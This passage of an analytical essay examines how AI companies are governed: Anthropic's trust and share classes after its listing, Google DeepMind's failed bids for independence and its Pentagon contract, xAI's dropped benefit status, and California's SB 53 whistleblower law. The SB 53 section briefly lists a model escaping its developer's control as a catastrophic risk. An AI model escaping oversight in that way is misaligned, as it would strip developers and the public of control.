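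Even a stronger trust might not have kept the commitment. Trustees who cared only about safety might have accepted Anthropic's argument, because a careful developer that stops may lose its influence over the rest of the industry. The trustees were also required to consider shareholders. Bahl and Robinson, who left in January after more than two years as trustees, praised the company's attitude to safety in statements that Anthropic (2026) published. Perhaps the remaining trustees looked closely at the change and agreed with it.

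However, Anthropic could have made the same argument about competitors in 2023, when it made the commitment. A promise to pause is useful mainly because it still applies when pausing would set the company back, as it would have by 2026. Anthropic had also used a very similar case to explain what the trust was for, writing in 2023 that the trust could make sure the company's leaders had an incentive to evaluate models for catastrophic risk and not to put "being the first to market" above everything else. If the trustees thought that dropping the commitment was consistent with that purpose, they could have explained why without revealing anything confidential about a model.

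Anthropic can still pause, but since February 2026 a pause has required either a decision by management or a demand from a majority of the board. A majority on a board of six or seven is four directors, and the trust had three after Kreps left.

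## Anthropic's stock market listing divides control

When Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026 to list its shares, it left the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) with the right to elect four of its seven directors. It gave its seven co-founders a majority of the general shareholder vote, so public investors cannot elect a director against the founders' wishes. It also gave its other employees a say in certain disputes with the trust. The company had asked existing shareholders in September to approve the founders' voting control, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Trading began on 19 November.

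### Five classes of stock

The table is based on Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company files before selling shares to the American public. The "general vote" covers almost everything shareholders decide, including the election of the three directors the trust does not choose.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Claim on profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
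| A | Public investors, the founders and other ordinary shareholders | General vote, one vote per share, 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The LTBT (one share) | Election and removal of four directors | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders, the Founder LLC (one share) | General vote, 50.1% | No |
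| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Amazon and Google, two of the largest outside investors, own Class N shares and so have no general vote. After the listing, Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google held 13.4%, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), which is based on the final prospectus. If every share had carried one vote, the two would have had more than a quarter of the votes. Google and six other companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Broadcom, bought another $26 billion of Class N shares in a private sale alongside the public one. Class N shares generally become Class A shares and gain votes when a holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer.

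These companies can influence Anthropic without voting. Five of the seven buyers already supply it with chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Their contracts govern when Anthropic can draw on promised financing and what happens if it does not pay its rent. About $70.7 billion of its contractual commitments falls due in the year after 30 September 2026. Zinner cautions that having these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company. But Microsoft, which also had no vote at OpenAI in November 2023, helped bring Altman back by offering jobs and computing power.

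Anthropic also put 846.8 million Class N shares into its own Public Benefit Fund, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). They were worth about $70 billion at the offer price of $83. The shares carry no general vote, so they give whoever runs the fund no control over the company.

### How the founders' majority works

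The founders own too little of Anthropic to control it with ordinary shares. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, owns only about 2%, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Class F shares give the founders control because they carry 50.1% of the general vote, however many Class A shares the company issues.

Suppose a pension fund proposes that Anthropic publish every safety report it sends to the trustees. If all the Class A shares favour the proposal and the founders vote Class F against it, it fails by 50.1 to 49.9. In practice the margin would be wider, because the founders also own Class A shares. Lichtenberg puts these at about 240 million each, or about 1.7 billion in total, roughly a tenth of the company's stock. The founders' share of Class A must be larger, because Amazon, Google and others hold non-voting stock. If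 the founders voted together, they would have more than 55% of the general vote.

In a passage of its S-1 that Lichtenberg quotes, Anthropic warned investors that their votes would generally not affect shareholder decisions or the choice of directors.

No single founder has this power. The members of the Founder LLC are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah, and any four of the seven can direct the whole 50.1%. If a majority can't agree, the LLC generally has to split its votes in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so the Class A result stands. For example, if Class A holders favour a proposal by 60 to 40, the LLC's votes also split 60 to 40, and the proposal gets 60% of the total vote.

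This rule probably won't matter much while all seven members remain, because a yes-or-no vote among seven cannot tie unless someone abstains. It matters more with six, who could split three to three. The number needed to direct the vote also falls as founders leave. Once only three are left, two can direct 50.1% of the vote, and those two could be the Amodei siblings. Class F lapses once the LLC has had fewer than three of the original founders for 90 days.

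The founders can keep this control while giving up most of their wealth. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity, and Lichtenberg calculates that a founder could give away 98% and still keep a say over Class F. The pledges weaken the founders' financial reasons to put profit first, at least once they have given the money away. The arrangement also lets people with very little money at stake direct the company.

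Investors have grown used to founder control. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of the companies that listed in the US in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. At many of those companies, founders hold a majority of the votes and can elect the entire board, whereas Anthropic's founders can elect only three of its seven directors.

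### What controlled-company status waives

Anthropic told investors that it is a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules. Nasdaq normally requires a majority of a listed company's directors to be independent, and requires independent directors to decide executives' pay and choose or recommend board candidates. A controlled company is exempt from these requirements, but it must still have an audit committee of independent directors to oversee its accounts and outside auditors.

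The waiver currently makes little difference to the board as a whole. In late October the board had six members. Dario and Daniela Amodei are executives, but the other four would probably count as independent under Nasdaq's definition, so Anthropic could meet the normal rule without the waiver.

The waiver matters more for the board's Nominating and Governance Committee, which receives advance notice of a new trustee's appointment and can contest one of the trustees' choices of director. An ordinary listed company would need all members of this committee to be independent. Nasdaq's rules would let a founder sit on Anthropic's committee, although the company can hold itself to a higher standard.

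### Who fills the seven board seats

The list of directors in this table comes from 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. Who elected each director before the listing determines which of the two groups they belong to.

| Seats | Who fills them | Directors in late October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three | The general vote, which the founders decide | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Yasmin Razavi |
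| Three | The LTBT alone | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan hold three of the trust's four seats, with one vacant |
| One "designated" seat | The LTBT, subject to a challenge by the nominating committee | As above |

Razavi, a partner at the venture capital firm Spark Capital, had been the outside investors' director. Investors no longer have a seat they can fill by themselves, so the founders gained control of a third seat, while the trust kept its four. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the founders and the trust can together elect every director.

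The trustees still choose their own successors, and their terms can be renewed without limit. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, calling this "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' part in selecting the first trustees could be seen either as a way to preserve the mission or as a reason to doubt the trustees' independence.

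According to Popular AI, the S-1 explicitly states that the trust and its trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. Bilanz had written that the trust could stop company decisions, but the S-1 statement suggests that the trustees can do so only through the directors they elect. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen nothing in the prospectus that explicitly requires the board to decide whether to release a dangerous model. OpenAI's memorandum, by comparison, names a committee that can halt a release.

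### How founders and employees can overrule the trust

After reading the full S-1, Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders would largely run Anthropic for as long as they held Class F, and that they and the employees could together overrule the trust. The clearest way to do so is through the designated seat. When the trustees choose the designated director, or remove that director without alleging misconduct, the nominating committee can refuse approval and send the decision to an employee vote. This fits Business Standard's pre-filing report, *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), which described the employees' stock as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues.

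The trustees therefore have undisputed control of three seats, the same number as the founders. They need the designated seat for a majority, and whenever the committee objects, the employees settle the dispute.

With the employees' help, the founders could overrule the trust without changing the charter. For example, the trustees might want Anthropic to postpone a training run by three months when all seven board seats are full. If three of the trust's directors supported the delay but the designated director joined the three directors elected by the founders in opposing it, the delay would fail by four votes to three. The trustees could then try to remove the designated director without cause, but the director would stay if the committee refused and the employees voted to keep the director.

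If the employees had sided with the trustees, the director would have lost the seat. But the committee could then have rejected the trustees' choice of replacement and called a second vote. While the seat was empty, the board would have been split three to three. The chief executive breaks ties under the certificate that loops read in early October, though the new charter may have changed that rule. Even if the trustees had won both votes, the training run might have started before they gained their majority.

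Employees can't nominate their own candidate under this procedure, and they vote only if the committee sends them a decision. An employee who thinks the trustees have been too timid therefore can't use the designated seat to force them to act. The trustees can also remove the designated director for misconduct without facing this challenge, though refusing to delay a model would hardly count as misconduct.

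It is hard to predict how the employees would vote. OpenAI's staff had no vote in 2023 but got their way by threatening to leave. Anthropic has given its employees a formal role in such a dispute, which could settle it with less damage. Its employees may also be more sympathetic to restraint, since Axios reported in November that many of them feared their strongest models were unsafe. But many of them own shares, and the executives they work for would be among those asking for their support.

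Abolishing the trust would be harder than outvoting it. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust. Previously, there were two ways to change the trust's rights in the certificate. One depended on preferred shares, and it cannot have survived in the same form because the five classes in the S-1 include no preferred stock. The other required 85% of all votes, excluding the trust's. If Anthropic kept that threshold and applied it to the general vote, the founders would need about 70% of the Class A votes in addition to their own 50.1%. Outside investors could not reach a simple majority without the founders.

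Under Delaware law, a charter amendment normally starts with the board, so the founders' three directors would need a fourth vote. Delaware law also requires a class's consent to any amendment that takes away its special rights, and for Class T that means the trustees' consent. The founders and employees could get around the trustees only if the trust had already accepted terms that allowed it. Mowshowitz's conclusion suggests that such terms may exist, but his summary does not distinguish overruling the trust from dissolving it. Stokel-Walker writes that any change to the structure would be very difficult and would require several parties to agree.

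The employees' stock may protect the trust as well as limit it. Popular AI describes Class E as voting stock for "specified protections". If the founders need the employees' agreement to override the trustees, they would have to persuade several thousand people, many of whom joined because of the company's stated mission, and they could hardly do so in secret.

### The training delay of November 2026

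On 30 November 2026, eleven days after trading began, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more powerful.

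Amodei announced the delay as chief executive. There appears to be no public record of a board vote or of any advice from the trustees. He may have consulted both, and the directors would have had good reason to discuss a change of this size. But nothing in the S-1 gives the trust a part in such a decision, and a chief executive can normally choose when a training run begins. Anthropic had probably decided on the delay before announcing it, since by 24 November a spokesperson had told Axios about a pretraining delay for security work.

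The announcement went somewhat further than the listing documents suggested. In October, Mowshowitz had interpreted the S-1 to mean that Anthropic would not act alone to limit the pace of frontier AI development, except by letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic then slowed one of its training runs without waiting for an industry-wide agreement.

The six-week training delay may barely postpone the arrival of dangerous AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the delay in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) and found that it postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or 5% to 7% of its length. Such a small effect is not surprising when smaller experiments continue and other companies keep training.

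The forecast leaves out some possible benefits of the delay. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its model weights harder to steal, or to find a fault in its training methods, the benefit could be much larger than three days of extra time. Outsiders can't yet judge that, and they can't tell whether the company would have been ready to start in November.

The delay is a weak test of the new structure. It shows that the founders can announce restraint soon after a listing without first winning over the shareholders, but the directors of an ordinary company could probably have done the same. Delaware courts would have deferred to them, and few investors would try to replace a chief executive over a six-week delay. A year-long pause would be a much harder test, because Class F protects the founders against votes but not against financial pressure. Anthropic would still owe its suppliers tens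 of billions of dollars, its competitors would release several new models, and employees would watch the value of their shares.

The delay provides even less evidence about the trust, because outsiders would have seen the same outcome whether the trustees urged it, opposed it or learned of it from the announcement. Amodei can also shorten or end the delay unless a majority of the board stops him. The trustees would be tested if he wanted to start early and they thought the security work was unfinished.

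### Protection from investors and from critics

Founder control has advantages for safety. Anthropic's shareholders can't vote out a chief executive for slowing down, and a hostile bidder can't take over the company by buying Class A shares. This removes the takeover threat that drives amoral drift in Hart and Zingales's account. Investors who dislike the arrangement can sell their shares or, if they own $2 million of stock, sue over how the directors balanced their duties.

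The same votes protect the founders from investors who want more caution. A pension fund that asked for a one-year pause would lose to Class F, just as a hedge fund that asked for faster releases would. Shareholders are not the most likely source of pressure for restraint, but large funds own shares in most of the economy and would suffer if one AI company caused a disaster. At Anthropic, these funds can only try to persuade the founders.

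This arrangement benefits everyone else if the founders are more careful than their investors, but critics say they are not careful enough. On 18 November, the day Anthropic priced its shares, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from AI, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signatories accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the company's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. By 24 November the center counted over 1,000 signatures, including those of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark.

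Anthropic's own filing supports the factual part of the charge. In Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning that its AI would do the work of improving AI, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. He also thought the company had played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The statement's conclusion is more open to dispute. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development, so they presumably disagree about what a safe company would do instead.

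Anthropic has answered this kind of criticism as it did for the February change, by arguing that stopping alone achieves little if competitors carry on. The argument has some merit, since the world might be no safer if Anthropic stopped and its researchers moved to a less careful company. But the same argument would excuse almost any decision to continue, and it depends on a judgment about competitors that the founders make largely for themselves.

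The signatories have no formal way to challenge that judgment. If a thousand of them each spent around $2,000 on about 24 shares, they could together meet the threshold for a suit over the directors' balancing, but they still could not elect a director. The trustees are the only people outside the company who can do that against the founders' wishes, and they don't appear to have commented publicly on the statement.

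The balance of control will change as the founders leave. Once Class F lapses, Class A holders will decide the general vote and elect three directors, giving outside investors real influence over the board for the first time since the listing. The trust's single share does not expire. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on, but considers it more a body for good governance than for AI safety. The trustees would then have to resist investors without the founders' votes to protect them, and would still need the employees' support whenever the nominating committee challenged their choice for the fourth seat.

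## Google DeepMind and xAI: safety structures refused or dropped

Anthropic's founders gave a trust the right to elect most of the company's directors. The founders of DeepMind, a London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, spent years asking for comparable independence and never got it. Elon Musk's xAI started in 2023 with a public benefit in its charter and removed it within about fourteen months. Neither Google DeepMind nor xAI has a separate body responsible for protecting safety, so they offer a rough comparison with the two companies that do.

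### What DeepMind's founders asked for

Google reportedly paid between $400 million and $650 million for DeepMind. The laboratory's leaders required that their technology never be used for military or surveillance purposes, according to The Verge Today's *Google deepmind staff call for end to military contracts*. They also reportedly made an independent ethics board a condition of the sale. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* reproduces a timeline of what happened to these promises, drawn up by Andreas Kirsch, a researcher at Google DeepMind. By his account, the board held one informal meeting in 2015, and Google then effectively abandoned it.

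DeepMind's managers next tried to protect the laboratory by changing its legal form. They discussed a partial spin-out with Google. According to TechYes' *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal story, the founders also suggested a nonprofit legal structure. They reasoned that no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Google ended the talks in April 2021. Singh (2021) reported in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* that an ethics board staffed mostly with Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

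Google had commercial reasons to refuse. It owned DeepMind, covered its large losses and wanted products in return. Under a partial spin-out, it might have kept paying for research it could no longer direct. Microsoft accepted roughly that position at OpenAI, and in November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman without consulting it.

### Why a subsidiary's leaders cannot bind the parent

A wholly owned subsidiary has one shareholder, its parent, which can replace the subsidiary's directors at any time. If DeepMind's board had resolved in 2016 never to sell to an army, Google could have asked the directors to reverse the resolution and replaced them if they refused. It could also have moved the researchers, code and computers to another part of the company, where the resolution would not apply. Google reorganised the laboratory in 2023 by merging it with Google Brain, another of its research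 teams, to form Google DeepMind.

A contract between Google and DeepMind would not have helped much, because Google controlled DeepMind and could have made it agree to cancel the contract. A parent company is bound only if someone outside its control holds a right that the parent cannot take back. The OpenAI Foundation holds such a right through its Class N shares, and Anthropic's trust does through its Class T share.

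DeepMind's founders might have kept a right of this kind as sellers if they had written their conditions, and a way to enforce them, into the sale contract. The terms are not public, and none of the founders appears to have sued over them. Their bargaining power was greatest just before the sale. Afterwards they could threaten to resign, which was a serious threat because such researchers are scarce, but each founder could resign only once.

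Demis Hassabis, a founder and longtime chief executive of DeepMind, eventually gave up on a formal structure. Kirsch quotes him as saying that he put the energy from the negotiations into "creating real trust", and that "Safety isn't about governance structures." He is partly right. OpenAI's board had ample formal power in 2023 and still lost its dispute with Sam Altman within five days, whereas an executive whom the parent company trusts may influence many decisions without open conflict. But that influence belongs to one person and ends if he leaves or loses the argument. Outsiders also can't tell how much of it he ever had.

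### The advisory council of 2019

While those talks continued, Google set up its own outside council, which could advise on AI projects but not stop them. Walker (2019) announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*. MIT Technology Review's *Google's AI council faces blowback over a conservative member* reported that the eight members, including economists, philosophers and technologists, were to meet four times a year and write reports giving Google feedback on its AI projects.

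Two of the council's members proved controversial. Dyan Gibbens ran a company that developed autonomous systems for the defence industry, and Kay Coles James was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Within days, nearly 2,500 Google employees and more than 300 outsiders had signed a petition to remove James, as Common Dreams' *Worker Power Wins* (2019) reports. Googlers Against Transphobia had organised the petition. On 4 April, nine days after the announcement, Walker wrote that the council "can't function as we wanted" and ended it.

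The petitioners had asked Google to remove one member, but it dissolved the whole council. About 2.5% of Alphabet's roughly 100,000 employees had signed, compared with the 97% of OpenAI's staff who demanded Altman's return. Google probably gave way so easily because it lost nothing by ending the council. Walker promised to find other ways to get outside opinions, but Google did not replace the council with an outside body that had power over its decisions.

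### Who oversees Google DeepMind now

Google DeepMind has two internal safety councils. The Responsibility and Safety Council reviews projects, and the AGI Safety Council, led by the co-founder Shane Legg, considers extreme risks. Both can draw on people who understand the models, which part-time directors usually do not. But the members work for the company whose projects they review. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, had experts assess the leading developers in July 2026. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reported that it was unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the agreement of its executives.

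The board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, oversees Google DeepMind. Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) classifies seven of the ten directors as independent, including the chair, John Hennessy. Only independent directors sit on the committees for audit, risk, pay and nominations. This is a respectable board by the usual tests, but Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold 27.4% and 25.3% of the votes through Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. Together they can elect or remove all ten directors, whereas Anthropic's founders can elect three of seven.

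In October 2025 Alphabet created a Risk and Compliance Committee, as it had agreed to in settling a derivative suit over its antitrust record. The committee covers legal, policy, reputational and operational risks, "including those related to AI, as needed". It met once that year. Its three members also make up the audit committee, which met thirteen times.

A Canadian church pension plan and other investors thought this left a gap. In June 2026 they asked shareholders to support adding AI oversight to the audit committee's charter, and complained that Alphabet had removed civil and human rights from both committees' charters in October 2025. The board answered that all ten directors regularly discuss AI, so no single committee needs the task. Shareholders rejected the proposal by a wide margin.

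The table shows the vote results for this proposal and three related ones. The last column, from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), estimates the result without Class B shares by assuming they were all voted as the board recommended. That assumption is reasonable because directors and executives hold 92% of Class B shares.

| Proposal, June 2026 | Support as counted | Estimated support without Class B |
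| --- | --- | --- |
| One vote for every voting share | 31.1% | 95.9% |
| Report on oversight of data used for AI | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| AI oversight in the audit committee's charter | 3.7% | 11.5% |

Founder control defeated the proposal for equal voting rights, which outside investors overwhelmingly supported. The proposal on AI oversight would have failed even without the founders' votes, since almost nine-tenths of the outside votes did not support it. Investors may have accepted the board's answer or thought a new line in a charter would change little. With equal voting rights, they could replace Alphabet's directors, but these votes give little reason to expect that they would use that power for safety. TechGraph's *Alphabet Shareholders Reject All 13 Proposals, Re-elect Entire Board* reports that shareholders rejected all 13 proposals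 from other investors the year before.

### The Pentagon contract

The promise about military use outlasted the ethics board. In 2018 Google published AI principles that excluded weapons and surveillance. DeepMind employees later objected that militaries were getting access to their technology through Google's cloud business, and in 2024 some asked for a new governance body to prevent it. Google removed the exclusions in 2025, in a post that Hassabis co-wrote.

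In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". The OECD's *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026) describes a contract without restrictions on autonomous weapons or surveillance. International Business Times UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reports instead that the contract rules out both uses where there is no human oversight, but denies Google any power to control or veto lawful government decisions. If that is right, the two accounts differ less than they seem to, because Google has given up the means to enforce the contract's limits.

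Staff objected in larger numbers than in most safety disputes. More than 600 signed an open letter against the contract. Alex Turner organised a petition asking Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, to fight it, and over 250 people at Google DeepMind signed. Turner's alternative contract, which reached two policy executives through Hassabis, included a review body that Turner had proposed Dean lead. In Transformer's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind Pentagon deal then quit*, Turner writes that he learned of the signing from a group chat at 11:45 one night because Google had not announced it internally.

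In 2019 a petition ended the advisory council in days, so staff pressure can work at Google. It probably failed over the Pentagon contract because Google had more to lose. Dissolving the council saved Google some embarrassment, but refusing the Pentagon would have angered the government and lost Google a contract reportedly worth up to $200 million. Dean left Google that summer. Turner welcomed the departure in a note added to *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), though he found no public information that the contract was the reason.

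Hassabis maintains that DeepMind's principles have not changed. He may have argued against the contract in private and lost, or he may have come to think that an elected government should decide how its armed forces use AI, which is a defensible position. An ethics board like the one promised in 2014 would at least have had a duty to give its view before Google signed.

### xAI's benefit status

Musk created xAI in March 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, the state's version of a PBC. Its stated purpose was "a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole", according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*. Nevada law required xAI to assess that impact yearly and to report on it publicly. On paper, this is stricter than Delaware's rule, which requires a statement to shareholders every two years.

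Nevada records cited in Sacra's *xAI Ends Public Benefit Status* show that xAI had removed the public benefit language from its charter by 9 May 2024. The company did not announce the change, and in May 2025 one of Musk's lawyers in the suit against OpenAI still seemed unaware of it. The public learned of it in August 2025, when CNBC reported on filings found by Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology.

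The advocates accused xAI of using the status for publicity. According to Dailymotion's summary of the CNBC report, xAI had never published the impact reports expected of a benefit corporation. That supports the accusation, although the company was barely a year old when it dropped the status and may not have got round to publishing any. The change made little practical difference, since xAI had published no impact reports and its directors are not known to have used the legal reason the status gave them to put the public ahead of profit.

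The episode shows how easily such a commitment can end. Unlike OpenAI, xAI had no charity behind it and needed no outside body's consent, so it could make the change without telling anyone.

### What SpaceX's listing changed

xAI merged with Musk's social network X in 2025, and in February 2026 his rocket company, SpaceX, acquired the combined business. That put xAI in the same position as Google DeepMind. Its managers can make promises about safety, but the parent can overrule them. SpaceX then listed its shares in June 2026, on terms that leave almost nobody able to overrule Musk.

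To Vima's *SpaceX IPO is designed to keep Musk in absolute control* puts Musk's share of SpaceX at 42.5% of the equity and 83.8% of the votes after the listing. Only a vote of the Class B shares, which he controls, can remove him as chief executive or chair. SpaceX also uses the exemptions from board-independence rules available to controlled companies, according to Fortune (2026). Musk is chief executive, chief technology officer and chair, so he would chair any board discussion of a dangerous model that he had decided to build.

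A shareholder who wants to sue has three main obstacles:

- **The stake.** A derivative suit requires 3% of the shares, worth $52.5 billion according to Traders Union's *SpaceX IPO governance structure raises shareholder accountability risks*. That is about 5% of all the stock Musk does not own. At Anthropic, one share should be enough for a suit over the duty of oversight.
- **The forum.** Shareholders must generally take their claims to private arbitration, without a jury.
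- **The cost.** They cannot bring a class action or combine their cases.

The ban on class actions may matter most for ordinary investors. If SpaceX misled shareholders about an accident involving one of its models and 10,000 of them lost $3,000 each, their combined loss of $30 million would be plenty to pay for a lawsuit. But few of them would start an arbitration alone to recover $3,000. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* (2026) concludes that SpaceX copied everything in federal securities litigation into its arbitration rules except the class action.

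Private arbitration also produces fewer public documents, so SpaceX's shareholders would find it very hard to obtain the kind of record from Musk that he obtained from OpenAI through his lawsuit.

Three large public pension investors, including CalPERS, which manages the pensions of California's public employees, objected in a letter of 13 May. They called the arrangements "novel and extreme", according to Truth on the Market's *SpaceX and the New Geography of Corporate Governance* (2026). The best defence is that SpaceX disclosed the terms beforehand, so anyone who disliked them could refuse to buy. SpaceX also warned in its prospectus that the rules might discourage lawsuits against its directors, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX Becomes the First Major IPO Issuer* (2026). This is a good answer to investors, but people who own no shares bear much of the risk from an AI model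 and never had the choice to refuse.

Musk's control would also let him slow xAI down without asking anyone. He agreed in September 2026 that AI development needed to slow.

### Whether safety practice follows structure

The Future of Life Institute's index is the most recent broad comparison of the companies. Seven AI and governance experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas, using public material and survey answers. The evidence cutoff was 3 June 2026, before SpaceX's listing and the Hugging Face break-in. Each expert chose how to weigh the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 to 4. The first three scores below come from eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) and the last from MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*.

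| Developer | Who could choose most of the board | Score | Grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | Page and Brin, through Alphabet | 2.01 | C |
| xAI | Musk, through SpaceX | 0.65 | F |

The ranking gives only limited support to the case for special structures, because the index partly measures structure itself, with governance and accountability as one of its six areas. Anthropic and OpenAI took the top two places, which would happen only once in 36 times if chance alone ordered the nine companies. But OpenAI leads Google DeepMind by only 0.27 points, less than Anthropic's lead over OpenAI. Google DeepMind is also much closer to both of them than to xAI, although neither Google DeepMind nor xAI has a separate safety body.

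A company's founders could explain both its structure and its practice. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety and then designed the trust. They would probably have published more safety evaluations than xAI even if they had set up an ordinary company. The companies also differ in money, staff and age. Google has had years to build safety teams, whereas the reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. Four companies, or even nine, are too few to separate the effect of the board from these other differences.

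Following one company over time removes some of these differences, but xAI's record does not clearly show an effect of structure either. xAI dropped its benefit status about nineteen months before the previous index, published in December 2025, which ranked it fourth. It fell to seventh in July 2026. Its merger with SpaceX between the two editions could have contributed, as could staff departures or better work by the companies that overtook it. Meta, whose founder Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of its votes, rose from sixth to fourth over the same period.

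Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. This commitment would have been the hardest to keep, and companies with and without special corporate structures retreated from it. Competition seems a better explanation than anything about their boards.

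Structure has a clearer effect on who is responsible for a decision. Outsiders know that the SSC can stop an OpenAI release against management's wishes, and they can name its members, even if they don't know whether it has ever done so. Nobody outside Google can name the equivalent group there. However, Google DeepMind's safety framework covers models used only inside the company, while the reviewers urged OpenAI to assess the risks of such models before broad internal use.

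The Pentagon's demands were a more direct test, because several companies faced them within months of each other. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and xAI accepted terms similar to Google's, and that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it became the only AI laboratory to refuse. Turner thought OpenAI's restrictions were somewhat stronger than Google's, but a company under a nonprofit, a subsidiary of Alphabet and a company under Musk all agreed to broadly the same terms. Anthropic refused before its trust had appointed a majority of the directors, so its managers' convictions probably explain the refusal better than the trust does.

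## Routes from employees to the board

In the dispute over the Pentagon contract, Google's staff relied on petitions and on a chief executive willing to forward a proposal. Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 law has required the largest AI developers to give some employees an anonymous way to raise concerns, and to pass those concerns to the directors. This requirement is close to one of the requests in the Right to Warn letter. Some academics would go further and give employees or outside experts power over the company's decisions.

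### What SB 53 protects

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million count as large and have extra duties. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* reports that in January 2026 only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to be frontier developers, and only OpenAI was large. The list is presumably longer now, because newer models take more computing power to train.

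California already protected employees who reported a breach of the law, and SB 53 widened this protection by adding new legal duties for AI developers. Large developers must now publish a safety framework, follow it, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

If a danger breaks no law, SB 53 protects only a "covered employee" who reports it, meaning someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI thinks this probably includes most people whose work relates to AI safety and might include anyone who works on information security. On a narrow reading, it includes only the team that handles catastrophic risks. The definition excludes contractors, although developers often hire them to test models. A late amendment removed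 them, according to the California State Assembly's September 2025 analysis of the bill.

The danger must also result from a "catastrophic risk". That is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
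- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- by escaping the control of its developer or user.

The definition therefore excludes a danger to exactly 50 people, as well as a cyberattack of any size if a person directs it. It also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so Turner's objection to the Pentagon contract would probably not have qualified.

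Under SB 53, the employee may report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate. The law doesn't list journalists or outside evaluators, so it would have offered little protection for Korbak's conversations with METR. It doesn't name directors either, though a letter to the board would probably count as a report to people with authority over the employee.

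### The anonymous channel

Section 1107.1 of the Labor Code (as published by FindLaw) requires a large developer to let covered employees report anonymously if they believe in good faith that there is a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53. The developer must update the person who made the report every month on its investigation and the actions it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any officer or director accused in the report.

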